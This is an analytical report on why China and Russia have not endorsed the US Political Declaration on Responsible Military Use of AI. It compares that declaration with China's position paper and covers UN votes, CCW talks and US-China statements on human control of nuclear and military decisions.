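# China's and Russia's positions on the US Political Declaration on military AI

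## What the US declaration asks, and what China had proposed before it

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a two-page, legally non-binding statement on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States launched it in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. China and Russia have not. China had submitted its own proposal, a position paper on military AI, to a UN weapons conference in December 2021. Both documents came out of an earlier debate about autonomous weapons.

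### The forums

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that has 128 parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). An expert group has led the discussions since 2017 and works by consensus, so a single state can block agreement.

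The group has agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) recount in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It has not agreed on a definition of the weapons. In 2025 most members wanted to drop the word "lethal" from the working description, but China, Russia, Israel and the United States insisted on keeping it. In November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), but Ziegler notes that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

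From 2023 governments also began to discuss military AI more broadly, including software that helps commanders choose targets, plan operations or sift intelligence. The Netherlands, with South Korea as co-host, launched a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has ended with its own document. At Seoul in 2024, 63 countries adopted a "Blueprint for Action"; China attended but declined to join, as Palayer and Bruun (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, an earlier edition of the Stockholm chapter. After the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted only 40 endorsements of that summit's document. Neither China nor the United States endorsed it, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

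China was among 57 governments that backed a joint "Call to Action" on military AI at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, according to a note in the American Journal of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). The United States unveiled its declaration at the same event. Some reports confuse the two documents and say China endorsed the declaration, which it never did. Russia backed neither document, and the organizers had not invited it to the summit.

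### From the February text to the November text

Bonnie Jenkins, then the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control, presented the declaration on 16 February 2023 and invited all states to join, according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023). Much of its content was already policy. The Department of Defense had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and NATO had followed with similar ones. The State Department was also offering an alternative to a treaty. The United States opposes a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* quotes the analyst Shannon Bugos, who traced the framework to the Geneva talks, where a significant number of states wanted a binding ban.

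No other state publicly signed the declaration at first. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the United States as "largely speaking alone" with the February version. The United States then revised the text to broaden support for it.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve practices in the February version of the declaration. The November version has ten. The State Department removed a sentence on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also moved the promise of further talks from the practices to a separate list of commitments, and in doing so dropped a line about applying the practices to exports of military AI.

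Some of the smaller edits matter too:

- In February, personnel were to exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment". The November text keeps the care and omits the judgment.
- In February, states were to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for military AI. The November measure has no duty to publish, though endorsing states do promise to release "appropriate information" about what they are doing.
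- In February, states were to design systems so that they could disengage or deactivate them if they misbehaved. In November this became one example of a suitable safeguard.
- The November text has some additions. States should consider how AI might improve the protection of civilians, and training should reduce automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking about it.

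On balance, the later version is looser. The US probably loosened it partly to get other states to join, although Palayer and Bruun attribute only the removal of the nuclear provision to other states' objections.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary by a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the text and an Army adviser on the law of war. On 13 November, the U.S. State Department's official release, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), put the number at 45 states besides the United States. The total had reached 47 by 22 November, according to a Defense Department news report, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for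 global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). It was 54 in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and 58 at the end of that year, according to Palayer and Bruun, who cite the State Department's list. More than half of the early signatories were European, and Japan, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic also joined. Wang noted China's absence at the time in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*.

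### What an endorsing state takes on

Endorsement creates a political commitment. Steene and Jenks, who write openly as promoters of the declaration, say that it neither adds to nor changes a state's obligations under international law. Endorsing states say that they "will" do six things: carry out the measures, make their commitment public and release information about it, support other efforts at responsible use, keep talking to one another, promote and refine the measures, and raise the subject with the rest of the world. The text provides for no inspections, deadlines or penalties. A government that endorsed it and then did nothing would break no law, though its partners could fault it for breaking its promise.

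In the declaration, "military AI capabilities" covers weapons as well as decision-support tools, intelligence analysis, payroll, and software that helps decide whom to promote. Under the declaration, armed forces should adopt its principles and put them into practice for all of these.

Under the declaration, states should also take steps to ensure that they use military AI consistently with their legal obligations, above all under international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. The example in the text is a legal review; Steene and Jenks add training in the law of war and channels for reporting violations. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence" applications. The American model for this oversight is a Pentagon directive that requires senior review of most autonomous weapons before formal development and again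 before fielding.

States should also minimize *unintended* bias. The measure is limited to unintended bias because armed forces sometimes want a bias. For example, an army short of air-defense officers might weight its promotion software in their favor. The people who develop, deploy and use a system should exercise "appropriate care", which is the vaguest of the ten measures after the November edits.

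Under the declaration, developers should use data sources, design procedures and documentation that the state's own defense personnel can understand and audit. Steene and Jenks stress that this measure gives no access to anyone outside a country's defense establishment, so rivals and allies learn nothing from it directly. People who use a system or approve its use should also have enough training to know what it can and cannot do and to judge each situation for themselves.

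The declaration says that every system should have an explicit, well-defined use, and that states should test it rigorously within that use over its whole life. Testers need to know what a system is for before they can decide whether it is safe. The declaration also calls for monitoring systems that keep learning after deployment, in case they lose safety features. Testing should be more rigorous when a failure could do more damage.

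Finally, states should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended behavior and disengage or deactivate the system. These safeguards may be automatic. Steene and Jenks cite the monitoring and self-destruct systems on space-launch vehicles, which react faster than a human controller could.

The endorsing states began to work on all this at their first plenary, in March 2024. The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump, and the states planned three working groups: one on testing and safeguards, one on training and documentation, and one on legal review, senior oversight and bias. It is doubtful that much of this work continues. *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, refers to the capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration, and the past tense suggests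 a lull, though it is thin evidence.

### China's paper of December 2021

China submitted its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to the CCW's sixth review conference, according to *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute. The position paper has a preamble and eight points, most of them about what "countries" in general need to do.

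Its first point, on strategy, is that countries, "especially major countries", should develop military AI prudently and "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", to avoid miscalculation, escalation and damage to the strategic balance. Its second point, on military policy, is that countries may build advanced weapons for legitimate defense but must never use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. China also opposes using an AI advantage to undermine another country's sovereignty or territorial security.

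The third point, on law and ethics, is closest to the American text. China says new weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, and countries should try to reduce collateral casualties and prevent misuse. It refers to "national or regional" ethical norms, which leaves governments much room to apply their own.

Under the fourth point, technological security, weapon systems "must be under human control", and countries must make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". China also wants limits on the military use of AI data. The fifth point, research and development, covers self-restraint, human involvement throughout a weapon's life cycle, operator training, and the principle that a human always bears final responsibility.

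In the sixth point, on risk management, China recommends "tiered and categorized regulation". This presumably means stricter rules for more dangerous applications, though the paper lists no tiers. China also calls on countries to avoid premature use of technology that could do serious harm, and to guard against its spread.

The last two points deal with relations between states. China wants countries to work towards "a universal international regime" and norms based on broad consensus, and it wants developed countries to help developing ones govern the technology. It also opposes "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security" and wants countries to remove man-made barriers in science and technology. The demand to remove barriers reads as a complaint about restrictions on technology transfer and has little to do with military conduct on the battlefield.

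Outside commentators were skeptical of the paper. The Next Web's *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed it as "gibberish" and quoted the analyst Megha Pardhi's suggestion that Beijing might want rules because it feared it could not catch up. The Takshashila Institution saw the paper as an attempt to look like a responsible power. Either motive is possible, but the merits of the proposals don't depend on why China made them.

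### The two texts compared

| Subject | Political Declaration (November 2023) | China's position paper (December 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| International law | Use AI lawfully; take steps such as legal reviews | Ensure that new weapons comply with the law |
| Human responsibility | Accountable use within a human chain of command | Weapons under human control; humans bear final responsibility |
| Stopping a system | Deactivation as one example of a safeguard | Efforts to ensure suspension at any time |
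| Training | Users and approvers understand a system's limits | "Necessary training for operators" |
| Safety | Rigorous testing over the whole life cycle; monitoring of systems that keep learning | Better security, reliability and manageability; no test procedure |
| Grading by risk | Senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Tiered regulation, with no tiers listed |
| Bias, audits, defined uses | Specific measures on all three | Nothing specific |
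| Military advantage | Nothing | No pursuit of absolute advantage or hegemony |
| International rules | Talks among endorsing states; outreach to others | A universal regime; norms based on broad consensus |
| Access to technology | Nothing | Help for developing countries; no ideological lines |

A state could accept both documents without contradiction. They broadly agree on law, human responsibility, training and safety, and the American text is mostly more detailed. A defense ministry could turn the American measures on testing, audits and defined uses into instructions for its staff. It would struggle to do the same with China's call for "self-restraint" in research, or to define when an advantage becomes absolute.

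The exception is human control, where China's wording is firmer on its face than anything in the November declaration. The declaration refers to a responsible human chain of command but has no sentence requiring human control of weapons, and the revision dropped an earlier phrase about human judgment.

The remaining difference is in subject. The declaration covers what each military does internally, with its own engineers and officers. China's paper is largely about what powerful states owe to others, which the declaration does not address.

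Neither text bans autonomous weapons. Steene and Jenks assume they will be developed, since they use the reviews that American autonomous weapons must pass as an example of senior oversight. An official of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, called the February version of the US declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The Chinese paper's provisions for human control and possible suspension are restrictions of a sort, so The Next Web went slightly too far in finding no restriction there on machines that choose and fire on their own targets. But China did not define human control. An autonomous weapon, such as a drone that finds and attacks its own targets while an operator watches, ready to call it off, would arguably satisfy the provision.

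## Why China and Russia did not endorse

China could have endorsed the declaration without giving up anything in its own position paper, so it must have had other reasons not to. Neither China's reasons nor Russia's are easy to find. China's April 2025 submission to the UN doesn't mention the declaration, and neither do the two long papers on military AI that Russia wrote in 2025 and 2026. Any explanation has to rest on the two governments' wider positions, their treatment of similar texts, and analysts' interpretations of both. Russia's reasons can be inferred fairly safely because it rejects the whole idea of rules for "responsible" military AI, but inferences about China's are much less certain.

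### China's official position

In October 2023, shortly before the United States issued its revised text, China launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for governing AI worldwide. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), the April 2025 submission from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the initiative called on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in the research, development and use of military AI. A government could agree to this without changing its existing practices.

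In its submission, China asks for risk assessment in advance, training for personnel, and a testing system based on how risky an application is. The 2021 position paper had no test procedure, so here China has moved towards the American text. China repeats the earlier paper's positions on human control and absolute military advantage. It wants the UN to play "its due role" in building rules on a broad consensus, but it does not insist that every discussion take place there, since it also welcomes other "inclusive platforms".

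In September 2026 Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, criticized exclusive "small circles" in a speech to the Security Council, according to a Xinhua report on the Chinese military's news site (中国军网, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*, 2026). He was talking about technology in general, not the US declaration. He said that countries have a right to choose their own AI products, and that forcing them to pick sides would split technical standards and make systems incompatible. On military AI, he separately asked countries to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, not to attack civilians, and to leave the final decision to humans. At most, the speech suggests how Beijing might view the group of states that endorsed the declaration.

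### China at the REAIM summits

China's record at the REAIM summits is better evidence, because there it had to decide whether to endorse specific texts. It backed the Call to Action in 2023, then refused the Seoul Blueprint in 2024 and the A Coruña document in 2026. Dawn reports that China did not endorse the 2023 text either, but DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) lists it among the supporters. China was not the only country to refuse. Some 30 countries with government representatives at Seoul did not back the Blueprint, and only 35 of the 85 countries in A Coruña signed at the summit, according to Dawn.

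The texts grew more specific over those three years. DW calls the first one modest. At Seoul the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the earlier summit had been about shared understanding and governments were now moving towards action. The Blueprint called for appropriate human involvement, including human judgment and control over the use of force. The A Coruña document had 20 principles, which covered chains of command, testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. China may have been one of them, since it accepted the vaguest of the three documents and refused the other two, though three summits are a small sample.

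Li Chijiang, the foreign ministry official who led China's delegation in A Coruña, did not explain the refusal in the ministry's readout, which appears in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li repeated China's principles, promised that China would "maintain policy transparency", and said it would not engage in an AI arms race.

Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, gave reasons for China's position in a commentary summarized by Geopolitechs, though it concerns the A Coruña document rather than the US declaration. Beijing Daily is a Communist Party newspaper, so the commentary is unlikely to stray far from official thinking, but it is not a government statement. Jin wrote that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use" and saw nothing in the text to offset the advantages of states that had moved early. On this view, the existing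 framework could entrench Western dominance. Jin added that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy its own systems, and that both China and the United States thought the document was incomplete and had little practical force.

These reasons pull against one another. A text too vague to bind anyone could hardly hold China back.

### Weighing the explanations for China

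The simplest explanation is that China, which wants rules based on broad consensus, will not sign rules written in Washington. This may well explain its absence from the declaration, but it does not explain why China also refused to sign the A Coruña document. The United States did not sign that document either, so American sponsorship cannot be the reason. China's signature at The Hague shows that it does not object to every text with a Western host, since the Netherlands is a member of NATO, but the signature is weaker evidence of how China views a text that belongs to the United States alone.

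Jin's main theme is the fear that new rules would lock in other countries' lead. China's repeated official demand that nobody seek absolute advantage reflects a similar concern. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, a Chinese diplomat also complained at the UN in November 2024 that export controls can restrict the cutting-edge technology that poorer countries most need. However, the fear seems exaggerated as a reason for refusing this declaration, which does not limit anyone's research and has no provision on exports. China could more reasonably complain that the United States asks other armed forces to behave responsibly while offering no concessions on its own lead.

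China may also want to keep its military options open. The best evidence for this is China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to the CCW expert group. China proposed to divide autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. It gave five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

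- It carries a sufficiently lethal charge.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its own capabilities beyond what humans expected.

China said that states could consider a treaty against weapons with *all five* characteristics, modeled on the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. This category is very narrow because it excludes any weapon that can be switched off, can distinguish military targets from civilian ones, or runs software that doesn't change after manufacture. It is hard to imagine a commander wanting a weapon that had all five characteristics, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

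The acceptable category is also broad. These weapons may have a high degree of autonomy as long as they stay under human control, can be suspended at any time, and comply with the laws of war. Each country would decide on its own measures. China did not say how to treat a weapon that falls between the two definitions, such as one that nobody can recall but that attacks only radar stations. It argued that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defense.

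The US declaration bans nothing, so China could endorse it and still build these weapons. China does want that freedom, but this is a weak explanation for why it did not endorse. Endorsing would only require some openness about its practices and expose it to some criticism if it broke its promise.

American authorship is probably the most important of these reasons, though the other two also made endorsement less attractive. China had little to gain, because endorsing would have meant making promises about how its own armed forces work without any concession on the American lead in military AI, the subject it cares about most. This is an inference, and the evidence does not show how much each reason counted in Beijing.

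### Russia's objections

Russia has been much more direct. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it said that existing international law already applies in full to weapons with AI and that it sees no convincing reason for new restrictions or bans. It called talks on norms of "responsible" use premature, and said that "Western States" promote the concept using controversial criteria unknown to international law. By implication, this objection covers the US declaration, since both its title and its content concern responsible use.

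Russia accepts the principle of human control but wants each state to choose the forms of control for itself. It calls human control "an important constraint" and says that people always bear responsibility for their decisions to use force. It defines control broadly, to include making a system more reliable, limiting its targets or the area it operates in, testing it in realistic conditions, training the operators, and even supervising the production of its parts. It also says that either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon, which seems to allow one machine to supervise another.

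Russia also rejects several terms common in Western texts, including "meaningful human control", traceability and explainability, arguing that they have no general relation to law and politicize the discussion. It would presumably object to the American measure on documentation that defense personnel can audit for the same reasons.

A Russian officer could follow most of the declaration's measures without contradicting Russian policy. Russia's own list of ways to reduce risk includes testing at every stage of a system's life, operator training, protection against unauthorized access, and the ability to break off a mission on an operator's command. Russia also says that the official who orders the use of a weapon should understand how it works. It objects to the idea of an international standard of responsible behavior and to the people who would set it.

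Russia pressed this point in a June 2026 working paper. It asked who decides whether a state's use of AI is responsible, and by what criteria. It argued that the concept of responsible use serves to consolidate the lead of "a certain group of countries" and gives them complete freedom of action while holding back development in countries they consider undesirable. Jin made a milder version of this argument on China's behalf. Russia's question about criteria is fair, because the declaration has no body to judge states' conduct and no agreed test for doing so. But the lack of both also weakens the charge that the declaration constrains Russia.

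Russia considers the CCW expert group the best forum for discussing military AI. For questions the group does not cover, it supports using the UN Disarmament Commission, an advisory body open to all UN members. It opposes a new UN working group and calls the REAIM summits "destructive". Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, accused the organizers of such meetings of settling matters "behind closed doors" and then asking everyone else to approve them.

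The complaint about exclusion is partly true. According to DW, the Seoul organizers left Russia out because it had invaded Ukraine. The organizers in The Hague had not invited it either. But this does not explain Russia's absence from the declaration, which the United States opened to all states.

Russia has a veto in both of the forums it prefers, but both can also deadlock. At the Disarmament Commission's session in April 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) expressed "deep regret" that members could not even agree on an agenda. Two months later, Russia's working paper described the Commission as "ideally suited" to a dialogue on military AI.

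Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, gives a more sympathetic account of Russian policy in Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта неожиданная схожесть позиций России и США в военном ИИ* (2026). He argues that Russia and the United States hold similar positions because both see states as the main regulators of the technology and want to keep to existing humanitarian law. He was defending the two governments' conduct at the Geneva talks of August and September 2026, where, according to The Washington Post, they blocked work on a binding agreement and had passages on human control removed. Kozyulin argued that other participants had diluted the text with human rights and ethics. If he is right about the similarity, Russia is even less likely to have stayed out of the declaration because of the substance of American policy.

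### The votes at the UN

The UN General Assembly has considered a resolution on military AI in general every year since 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea write the text, which imposes no limits on any weapon. The 2024 version, adopted that December, encouraged states to cooperate on responsible military AI and asked the Secretary-General to gather their views (UN General Assembly, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, 2024). The 2025 version added three days of informal talks in Geneva.

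The table gives the November 2024 committee vote and two December 2025 votes of the full Assembly, the second on a separate resolution about autonomous weapons. The figures are votes in favor, against and abstaining.

| Resolution | Result | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 | 165–2–6 | Against | In favor | Neither against nor abstaining |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
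| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | Abstained |

The 2025 results come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Klare (2025) describes the American switch on the military AI resolution in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. China probably voted for that resolution in both years, since it is not listed among the opponents or abstainers, though it may have skipped the votes. The UN adopted the Dutch and Korean text for a third time in 2026, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*.

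In 2024 only North Korea joined Russia in voting no. Russia explained its 2025 vote at length (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). It said the draft promoted "an exclusively Western approach", exaggerated the risks of AI, and ignored Russia's wish to study how existing law applies. It also objected to the Geneva talks, which it thought the Disarmament Commission could hold at no extra cost. It still took part in the process and wrote its June 2026 paper for those talks.

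### The CCW decision of November 2026

Russia resists new rules even in the CCW, the forum it prefers. Nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons at the CCW's review conference in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The conference instead agreed to start drafting an "instrument" over the next two years and left its legal status open.

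*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day. By the last night, supporters of a treaty had given up a clear commitment to a binding protocol and were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" as well. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

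Løvold favors a treaty, and some of the account relies on informal conversations, but news reports agree on the outline. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to the United States as well. Løvold does not mention China. The outcome suits Russia, which had asked in its June paper for the expert group to continue under a new mandate after 2026.

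### How the two refusals differ

If the Netherlands or South Korea brought something like the ten American measures to the UN as a draft resolution, China might well support it. The change of sponsor and forum would remove the most plausible of China's objections. China uses the word "responsible" in its own papers, attends the summits, and has not opposed a UN text on responsible military AI. It also accepts in principle that states may need a new ban, however narrow. But China refused the Seoul and A Coruña documents, which were not American, and it might also refuse a detailed UN text.

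Moving the declaration to a different forum would not lead Russia to endorse it. Russia has already voted against a mild UN resolution on responsible military AI, and it gave its objection to the concept itself as one reason. It would have to abandon its view that existing law is enough before it could endorse the declaration or anything like it.

Both governments have promoted their own AI initiatives, but neither has proposed a rival text on how armed forces should use the technology. According to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a UN committee passed a Russian resolution on AI governance in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the draft left out military uses. China has set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Fu described it to the Security Council as the first intergovernmental organization for AI and invited more countries to join. In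 Xinhua's report of the speech, he presented it as part of general AI governance and did not mention it when discussing military AI.

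## What US and Chinese leaders have agreed about human control

### The nuclear sentence in the declaration

The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration had one measure on nuclear weapons, which asked states to keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about their use. Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called this a key proposal, and it came second in the list that Inside Unmanned Systems published, after compliance with international law. The November 2023 version, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) summarizes, has no measure on nuclear weapons.

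The revised text gives no reason for the change. Palayer and Bruun's explanation, that other states objected, is plausible. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the State Department was trying to sign up dozens. Some states without them may have seen the sentence as irrelevant, or thought endorsing it would suggest that they accepted nuclear use as a normal subject for military planning.

The United States dropped the commitment from the declaration but did not give it up. It had made the same promise with France and the United Kingdom in a 2022 working paper, according to the Stockholm institute SIPRI (2025). In May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean said that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, as GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports.

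### The Lima statement

China made a narrower promise six months later, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 alongside a summit of Pacific economies. According to the White House readout, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). China's readout recorded the same commitment, so neither government can easily disown it. The White House also reported that both leaders wanted to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way, which is close to the language of China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

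Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the statement as a foundation for the two countries to work together on nuclear risks and AI safety.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites it as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing *or executing* a nuclear launch. The statement does not mention the sensors that warn of an attack, the software that might draw up options for a response, or the communications that carry an order to the forces, which specialists together call nuclear command, control and communications. RSIS stresses the difference between keeping the decision human and keeping AI out of these systems. The SIPRI researcher Lora Saalman sees signs that both countries are putting more AI into them.

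### A false warning

A hypothetical case shows how much the wording leaves out. Suppose an American AI system combines satellite and radar data to detect missile launches. It reports forty missiles heading for the United States and puts the probability of a real attack at 98 percent. In fact there are no missiles, and the system has misread a pattern of sensor noise that wasn't in its training data.

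The officers on duty have seen the system get every exercise right, and they have about four minutes to check its report. They find nothing to contradict it, partly because the same software has already filtered the data on their screens. The president learns that the missiles will land in less than half an hour, chooses from a short list of responses, and orders a nuclear strike.

A human made that decision, so the United States has complied with the wording of the Lima statement. But the belief that an attack was under way, and the deadline that followed from it, came from the software. The president was in control in the sense of being able to refuse to act, but nobody in the room could independently check whether refusing was right. Three weeks after the Lima meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that governments need to do more than keep a human in the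 loop, and this kind of case is a good reason to agree.

The older American phrase covers detection better. Detecting an attack is plainly an action "critical to informing" the decision, so a government that promised human control over *all* such actions would have to involve people at that stage too. It might give analysts access to the raw radar data, or keep a second warning system that runs without AI. But the phrase does not specify how much involvement is enough, and an officer who spends thirty seconds confirming an alert would count as involved.

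The 2024 Seoul Blueprint used the wider "all actions" wording in its nuclear passage. China declined to join the Blueprint but accepted the narrower wording in Lima two months later. China may have objected partly to the nuclear passage, but the Blueprint covered many other subjects, so this sequence is weak evidence that it did.

The November 2023 declaration would also help in this case, because its testing measure would apply to the warning software and its training measure is meant to reduce automation bias, which was the officers' mistake. In this respect the United States has accepted more under the declaration than under the Lima statement, and China has accepted only the Lima statement.

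### The UN vote on nuclear command

In 2025 the UN General Assembly considered its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Klare reports that the resolution encourages states to study the risks together and calls on nuclear-armed states to act at once to keep humans in ultimate control of the weapons. One danger experts see, similar to the case above, is that false or corrupted data could "poison" a decision-making system and lead to a mistaken launch.

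The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. Klare does not report how China voted.

The American vote is awkward because Washington had already promised human control in 2022 and again in Lima. It may have objected more to the UN's role than to the principle. When it voted against the broader resolution on military AI that day, its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. The same worry could explain both votes, though the statement was about the broader text. Either way, the United States has been more willing to promise human control alongside a few nuclear powers than to support it in a resolution open to every state.

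### The Shenzhen understanding

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, including ordinary software that isn't superintelligent. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term. However, the Chinese list of outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

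The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement about military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing two different promises. The first was that people should always have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the second was that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

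The first promise is so broad that, taken literally, it would rule out a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, because the crew would have no time to take part in each decision. The second would allow the gun, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major military action. Bessent then gave a third version, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is the weakest of the three, because a general could comply with it by ordering an offensive and then leaving a thousand drones to choose their own targets for a week.

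Bessent did not say what makes an action "major", so two governments could sincerely accept the principle and still disagree about nearly every real case. The test could be the number of people at risk, the type of weapon, or the country under attack. A cyberattack on a power grid might kill nobody on the first day and still start a war. Many small attacks could each fall below the threshold but together amount to a campaign.

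Despite these gaps, the understanding, unlike the Lima statement, extends well beyond nuclear weapons. If both leaders did agree to it, it would be the two countries' broadest commitment to each other on military AI.

### China's account of the meeting

The Chinese government's readouts do not mention this agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report has the same sentence about control, and adds that Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation. It also records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. It is odd that the Chinese side listed an agreement this general but left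 out one on military AI.

There are two likely explanations. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, but his officials preferred not to publicize it. Or Bessent may have reported a general remark about human control as an agreement about military decisions. The second is plausible because Xi's remark repeated a line from the Chinese readout of the September summit, which Lonergan quotes, that "AI must be kept under human control". But the principle Bessent described fits China's position paper, so Xi would have had little reason to reject it.

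Neither government appears to have published a text of the understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither has explained how it will work. The Lima statement is narrower than the understanding but much better documented.

The next exchange in the governments' AI dialogue was a chance to fill in the details. Both said in September that it would take place by the end of November, but it is unclear whether it did. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.

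Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding. That may be optimistic, since the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips that same week. Lonergan argues that the September arrangements, which have no means of verification or enforcement, are best seen as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. No one has announced any means of verifying or enforcing the Shenzhen understanding either, so it would be reasonable to judge it by the same modest standard.

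### Russia's place in these talks

Russia was not part of the Lima statement or the understanding that Bessent described. Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen, however, and on the same day he, Trump and Xi issued a joint declaration. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that they agreed on energy and nuclear risks despite divisions over Ukraine, Iran and trade.

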